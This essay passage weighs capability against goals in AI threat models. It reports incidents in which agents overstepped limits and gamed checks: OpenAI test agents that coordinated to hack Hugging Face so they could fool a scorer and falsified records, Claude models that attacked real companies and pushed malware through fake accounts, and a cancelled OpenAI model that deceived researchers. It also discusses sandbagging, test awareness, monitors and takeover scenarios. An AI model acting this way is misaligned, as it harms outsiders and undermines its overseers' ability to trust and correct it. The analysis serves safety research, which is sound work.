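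A more serious objection is that the tests, such as science exams, could reveal little about what a model would do if its goal conflicted with its developer's. Nearly all of them had a correct answer, and the researchers believed training had aimed the models at it. Hägele and colleagues recognise this limit, and divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They expect the second part to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. They therefore think research on badly specified goals has become more important.

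Inconsistency can also be reduced. The researchers found that averaging several attempts divided the variance by roughly the number of attempts, so the average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of one. They doubted this would help agents acting in the real world, where an agent usually cannot undo an action and try again. But the finding suggests that a group of agents that compared their results might be more consistent than any of its members.

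### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It intended every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

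Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answer to any task without doing it. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from this search. An AI model sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and classified 97 as interested in the scorer, though METR had little time to check the sorting.

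Some 700 agents attacked a company largely to get around a check that they expected but OpenAI had not included. They could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

Over several days, hundreds of separate agents converged on one unwelcome aim, getting a passing score by cheating. This looks much more like steady pursuit of a goal than like a hot mess. In Hägele and colleagues' terms it is bias rather than variance, and it arose where they expected the danger to be, in a test that rewarded something different from what its designers wanted. The agents also showed plenty of confusion, announcing patterns in the computer faults that turned out to be wrong, sometimes with great confidence. Other agents then corrected them, which may be a crude version of averaging several attempts.

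The agents may not have been typical, because most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident supports the premise about resources better than the premise about staying in operation. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login credentials. This is consistent with their tasks being impossible, since an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by trying forbidden methods. But several agents ended their own runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed to stop after others pressed it.

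An agent pursuing a shared aim has no reason to keep running if stopping serves that aim better, so these sacrifices don't refute the by-product argument. But they show that a system can cause trouble without protecting itself. Some agents also helped "peers", which a human observer would probably call loyalty, even though nobody had given them that goal and helping didn't advance their own task.

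The agents' written reasoning comes closest to human intent in the broad sense, which includes harm that an actor knowingly accepts. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another, though part of a group that was hacking, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. Most went ahead, and one explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human.

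The agents showed little sign of hostility. Greenblatt wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records, but the agents were trying to fool the scorer. These records could still have misled a human investigator.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find information hidden on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

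The company found that the models were reckless, in that they tended to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Their reasoning was also biased, because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. On this account, the agents at OpenAI went further than these models, because they cooperated and took on one another's aims.

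The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the name matched the fictional one. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model stopped as soon as it realised the internet was real, though in most reruns it carried on. The original records already showed that the three models reasoned differently, and the reruns showed how easily each might have acted otherwise.

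Anthropic made a common mistake when it relied on Claude's account of its own motives. In July, it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The same reasoning also misled an automatic monitor, which treated the surroundings as simulated and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

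Analysts who estimate a government's intent rely on speeches and documents, and cannot replay a crisis with one fact changed. Researchers can do this with an AI model as often as they like, which is a great advantage, but the tests are simulations. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Before acting, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic was cautious about what this implied for the models' behaviour in the real world.

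These findings come from the company that made the models, which has reason to prefer the word "reckless" to "hostile". The company has given METR access for an independent investigation. If the findings hold, the incidents support a modest version of the by-product argument, in which a system harms outsiders while doing what somebody asked. Nobody died and the targets were companies' computers, so the harm was very far from extinction.

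### From harm to extinction

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible dangers than AI doom. His team at RAND, which had studied scenarios of nuclear war, disease and climate change, identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction: it would have to have that objective, control physical systems, get people to help it while staying hidden, and be able to operate without human support.

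The agents that attacked Hugging Face met none of these in full. They had no such objective, and they depended entirely on computers OpenAI was running. On 12 July many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity declined. METR did not learn why, but thought an outside process had probably ended them.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had the order of events wrong. An AI would first take control of society. It could then make some people kill others, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed no advanced technology once the killers were in charge. The AI could also take billions of years, since humanity would probably never regain control.

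The disagreement is largely about whether RAND's four requirements are separate obstacles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a one in ten chance of meeting each. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is one in 10,000. But an AI that already governed the world would control the physical systems, could command people's help, would have no need to hide, and would have time to learn to manage without people. Suppose taking control made it nearly certain that the AI would meet the three requirements other than having the objective. If the chance of taking control were also one in ten, the overall chance would be about one in 100.

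The reply is persuasive about what could happen after a takeover, but much of the difficulty then lies in the takeover itself. An AI would still have to win human help, avoid discovery and survive attempts to switch it off while people controlled the power stations. Human rulers who seemed secure have often lost control, though an AI might not share their weaknesses, such as old age and disputes over succession.

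The Observatory's scenarios also assume that the AI has some reason to kill everyone, so by themselves they do not remove RAND's first requirement, though the by-product argument might. Vermeer thought extinction would take sustained effort because people would try to survive and would find ways to do so. That is a good reason to expect survivors of a war or an epidemic, but a weaker one if an AI controls the land, energy or factories people would need and is using them for something else.

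## Whether AI threat models should weight goals above capability

Vermeer's team at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone and deliberately left out whether it would try. Torres thought the people who might use a dangerous tool mattered more than the tool itself. People who assess today's AI systems are similarly split between focusing on capability and focusing on intent, and some think neither approach works without the other.

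### Three ways to judge a threat

People who would judge an AI system mainly by its capability argue that its goals are hidden and can change. A developer can test whether a model solves a hard problem, but it is much harder to observe what the model would do with real power, and a new instruction may change what it would do. Preparing for everything a model could do also gives the developer some protection if it has misjudged the model's goals.

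Company safety policies mostly take this approach. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them. All three called for tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and set conditions for halting development if the company's protections were inadequate. In Scientific American, Vermeer similarly recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons and watching more closely for pandemics. These precautions would lower the risk of extinction from AI or any other cause, and nobody has to know an AI's goals to take them.

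The drawback of judging AI systems by capability alone is that every powerful system looks dangerous, as British submarines would to an American analyst who ignored British intentions. A capability test can't distinguish between two equally able models if one asks permission before doing anything drastic and the other doesn't. As models improve, more of them will cross any fixed threshold, making it less useful for identifying which ones to worry about.

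Torres is the clearest advocate of judging threats by goals. As FJehn summarises the practical argument, understanding what would-be attackers want gives a better chance of stopping them than studying every method they might use. The history of nuclear weapons seems to support this, because governments that could have killed hundreds of millions of people have mostly wanted to avoid it. If companies are going to build very capable AI systems anyway, it may be more useful to find out what the systems would do with their abilities than to measure those abilities.

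But that record covers only a handful of governments, run by people who wanted to live, so it is weak evidence about how a machine would behave. It is a much better reason to pay attention to a machine's goals than to expect them to be harmless.

Singer's multiplication is the classic way to judge goals and capability together, and METR has applied a version of it to AI companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. One concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the findings under motive, opportunity and means.

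As part of that work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and looking for a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. Because the tester supplied the motive, the exercise could measure only means and opportunity, not how likely a real Claude is to try. It is still a sensible way to study a system whose goals are uncertain.

A combined judgment can also leave its basis unclear. An assessor who calls the risk low may mean that the model is too weak to do much harm, that it is well behaved, or that someone is monitoring it. If the next model is stronger but no better behaved, the assessor would need to redo the assessment only if it relied on the model's weakness.

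### The dispute in military intelligence

In its manuals, the American military long told commanders to plan against what an enemy could do rather than guess what it would do. Several famous intelligence failures seemed to prove this advice right. In September 1962, for example, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because that would not fit its past behaviour. The first missiles had already arrived. Sherman Kent, whose office wrote the estimate, later argued that nobody could expect analysts to foresee an opponent's dramatic mistakes.

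In October 1973 Israeli intelligence analysts saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing near the front lines. This was good information about capability, but the analysts discounted it because they believed Egypt did not intend to start a war until it had better aircraft and missiles. They played down the danger until a few hours before both countries attacked.

Capability estimates have gone badly wrong too. In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, partly because they thought its industry could produce them. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet government had chosen to build only a few of its first long-range missiles, which were clumsy.

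What an enemy can do in five years depends on what it decides to build now, so a long-range forecast of capability includes a guess about intent. A forecast of AI capability does too, but the intent is the developer's rather than the model's. A company that wants agents able to work alone for weeks will probably train them for it, regardless of the models' own goals.

Planning against capability tends to exaggerate the threat, which wastes money and, as Singer feared, can alarm the other side into arming. Relying on intent saves money but risks a surprise if the estimate of intent is wrong. Most people would accept a lot of waste to avoid one surprise that could cause extinction. This is the best reason for starting with capability, but it doesn't show that an assessor should consider capability alone.

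### What "more weight" could mean

For an AI system, Singer's formula might become:

*risk = capability × chance of harmful goals*

A threat model can estimate risk by multiplying capability, the chance that an AI system could cause a catastrophe if it tried, by the chance that its goals would lead it to try. If capability is 0.5 and the chance of harmful goals is 0.01, the risk is 0.005. Halving either factor lowers the risk to 0.0025. Since neither factor counts for more than the other, it is unclear what giving goals "more weight" would mean.

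Squaring the chance of harmful goals to give it more weight would make the risk estimate misleading, most of all when that chance is small. A chance of 0.01 would become 0.0001, lowering the estimated risk a hundredfold without any change in the system. The result would also no longer be a probability of anything.

More weight makes better sense as advice about where to direct research. Take an invented system whose developer has tested it thoroughly and puts its capability between 0.3 and 0.7. The developer knows much less about its goals, and puts the chance that they are harmful between 0.0001 and 0.1. The extremes are:

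*lowest risk = 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00003*

*highest risk = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07*

The highest estimate is about 2,300 times the lowest. If more testing showed that capability was exactly 0.5, the risk could still be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.05, a factor of 1,000. If research instead showed that the chance of harmful goals was 0.003, the risk would be between 0.0009 and 0.0021, a factor of 2.3.

The difference matters when the developer decides whether to release the system. Suppose it will do so only if the risk is below one in 1,000. Knowing the system's capability exactly would never settle the decision, because at any capability between 0.3 and 0.7 the system would pass if the chance of harmful goals were at the low end of its range and fail if it were at the high end. Knowing the chance of harmful goals would usually be enough. If that chance is below 0.0014, the system passes even at its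 highest capability, and if it is above 0.0033, the system fails even at its lowest. Capability affects the decision only between those two figures, which span about 12 percent of the range for harmful goals on a logarithmic scale.

This conclusion depends on the ranges, which might have been reversed for an early chatbot. If its capability were certainly below one in 1,000, the developer could release it under the same rule without knowing anything about its goals. Research on goals becomes more valuable once a system is capable enough for its goals to matter.

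The most uncertain factor is not always the best one to reduce. If a year of research would cut the chance of harmful goals by a tenth, and disconnecting the system from the internet would halve its ability to do harm, the developer should disconnect it, even though the developer might learn more from the research.

### When both factors rise together

Multiplying the two averages assumes that capability and goals are independent, but training may link them. A developer that wants an agent to work alone for a long time will reward it for finishing. An agent that gives up at every obstacle, or keeps asking for help, finishes less often. This training could strengthen persistence along with skill, and a persistent agent may treat a rule as another obstacle to get around.

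Imagine that a planned model has an even chance of getting a little of this training or a lot. With a little, its capability would be 0.3 and its chance of harmful goals 0.001. With a lot, they would be 0.7 and 0.05. Multiplying the average capability by the average chance of harmful goals gives:

*0.5 × 0.0255 ≈ 0.013*

But the high values occur together, so the correct method is to work out each case and then take the average:

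*(0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.05) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.018*

The shortcut understates the risk by more than a quarter.

Some evidence links greater capability to misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that depart from what a system's developers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception and misalignment as developers trained them with more computing power. A more recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI planned to release in October 2026. It was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, it also deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

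A single model can't establish a trend, and part of the link may come from how people describe the same behavior. They call a model that doesn't check back with its user independent when they like the result and overreaching when they don't.

Greater capability could also make a model less likely to misbehave. A more capable model may better understand what its developers meant, and it will less often face a task that it cannot finish by permitted means. Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, although they had recognised that it was a simulation.

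The formula also fails for misuse, because people can supply the intent. A model with no harmful tendencies might still help someone who has them. Millions of users almost certainly include such a person, so the risk depends on how much the model would help and whether anything would stop it. That is a good reason to judge misuse mainly by capability. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices measured this kind of help without needing to assess the model's goals.

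A model's goals still matter somewhat, because a model that refuses dangerous requests is harder to misuse. But a user can sometimes trick a model into helping, and anyone with a copy may be able to train the refusals away. A developer relying on the model's good behaviour would need to be confident that it would withstand both tricks and retraining.

### Thresholds and a cancelled release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical capability-based policy. OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High threshold only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

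In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its policy, so capability thresholds remained central.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

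On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's deception and its willingness to overstep without checking back for directions.

Within a month, OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest capability threshold and withheld another because of how it behaved. The difference has a practical reason: a company can partly compensate for a dangerous skill by screening users and blocking certain requests, but it is much harder to build safeguards around a model that misleads the people checking it. The decision to withhold a model does not show that OpenAI now ranks goals above capability, since the same behavior in a weak chatbot would have been a nuisance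 rather than a reason to cancel a major release.

Thresholds also need consequences. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, complaining that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is immature, but a company under commercial pressure can use it to relax a limit just as the limit begins to matter.

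### Safety cases

A safety case can bring capability, goals and safeguards into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough, whereas a threshold policy may require no action until somebody shows that a model has a dangerous ability.

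On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wanted structured safety documentation before it continued any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI models could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

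By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different precautions for each stage. Models stay in a contained environment during research. Staff use requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release also requires protection against misuse. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

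Many of these measures limit opportunity. Cutting off internet access works against accidents as well as deliberate attempts, without changing a model's goals or capability. The measures get harder to maintain as a model nears release, because customers want it to use the internet and act for them.

### What METR's reviews relied on

Anthropic publishes something close to a safety case for its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

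Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If such severe misalignment did exist, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

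Anthropic gives four lines of evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training adversarially, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each, but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. If each independently cut the odds to a quarter, all four would cut them to 1/256. But if all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, such as that a badly misaligned model would show detectable signs of it, together they might be little stronger than one alone.

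In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

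Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, even though the review's verdict on the company's evidence about goals was fairly damaging. This makes it easier to trust the reviewers' agreement about the overall risk.

An assurance based on limited capability won't last long when capability is rising fast, and it may be hard to tell when it no longer holds. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had saturated, meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to distinguish further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed in November that the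 catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

So capability is not always the easier factor to measure. The invented example above assumed the developer knew it to within a factor of about two, which may be optimistic for abilities such as original research.

### Models that recognise a test

Propensity is harder to measure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testing the most dangerous actions with real consequences would itself be dangerous, so assessors have to simulate them and hope the model behaves as it would if the consequences were real.

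A test can reveal much less about a model's goals if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has harmful goals, and a harmless model would pass the test 99 percent of the time. If a harmful model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If a harmful model usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.9 percent. Repeating the test would not help much if the model recognised it every time.

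People have disagreed over this problem in practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network that was deliberately connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

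Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The cause matters for forecasting because better training should carry over to real work, at least in part, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test will not.

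METR (2026) raised the same doubt in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic over a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that this awareness might be more common than it believed. It also mentioned that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

Capability tests have a related weakness, since they depend on the model trying. A model that deliberately did poorly, which researchers call sandbagging, would look less capable than it was. Models may also underperform without meaning to, as they did when they stopped measuring blocks too soon. A low score is good evidence of low capability only if the assessor has reason to think the model tried. That is a judgment about the model's goals, so an assessor cannot separate capability from goals entirely.

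### Scientist AI

If goals are dangerous and hard to measure, developers could try to build systems without them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposed this with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would understand the world very well but not try to change it. One co-author was Matt MacDermott, whose measure of goal-directedness was used to score the cheese-seeking mouse.

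The Scientist AI design combines a world model, which produces theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, so the system should report how uncertain it is and not commit to one theory too early. It would learn to estimate how likely a statement is, given everything it has seen, whereas an ordinary agent learns to choose actions that bring a reward.

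Even a system that only makes forecasts could influence events, because a forecast about an election might change how people vote. If the system were rewarded for accuracy, it might learn to make forecasts that help bring about the outcomes they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this by keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They would also have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything.

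They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, the opposite of what they found in existing models. Its training problem has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring it closer to that solution. In the formula, capability would rise while the chance of harmful goals stayed near zero.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could help human scientists with research, help them build smarter AI safely, or act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It could do this without determining whether the agent meant harm, so it could also stop harm caused by mistake or as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

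A guardrail would have to be extremely strict. If it allowed any action with less than a one in a million chance of catastrophe, an agent that took 100,000 actions just under the limit would have nearly a 10 percent chance of causing one. The guardrail would also have to estimate tiny probabilities from very little data, for events that have never happened.

A more basic objection is that people would turn the system into an agent. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz responded to the general idea of relying on AI without goals, though not to Scientist AI specifically: "We can and will effectively give it a goal." A user could easily do this by asking the system which of several actions was most likely to achieve some aim, having another program carry it out, reporting the result, and asking again. Even if the answers were honest, the two programs together would still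 pursue the user's aim.

Companies would have strong reasons to do this, because customers pay for work as well as explanations. Mowshowitz expected competition to push developers into giving AI more and more autonomy even if they knew how to keep it a mere tool. A year after the Scientist AI proposal, all four companies in METR's pilot were using agents in their own operations.

The proposal is therefore strongest against an AI that acquires a dangerous goal nobody chose. It is much weaker when people choose such a goal, because its guardrail protects only those who install it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some operators might deliberately release a self-preserving AI for profit or to do harm, and that others might do so because they want superintelligent machines to replace humanity.
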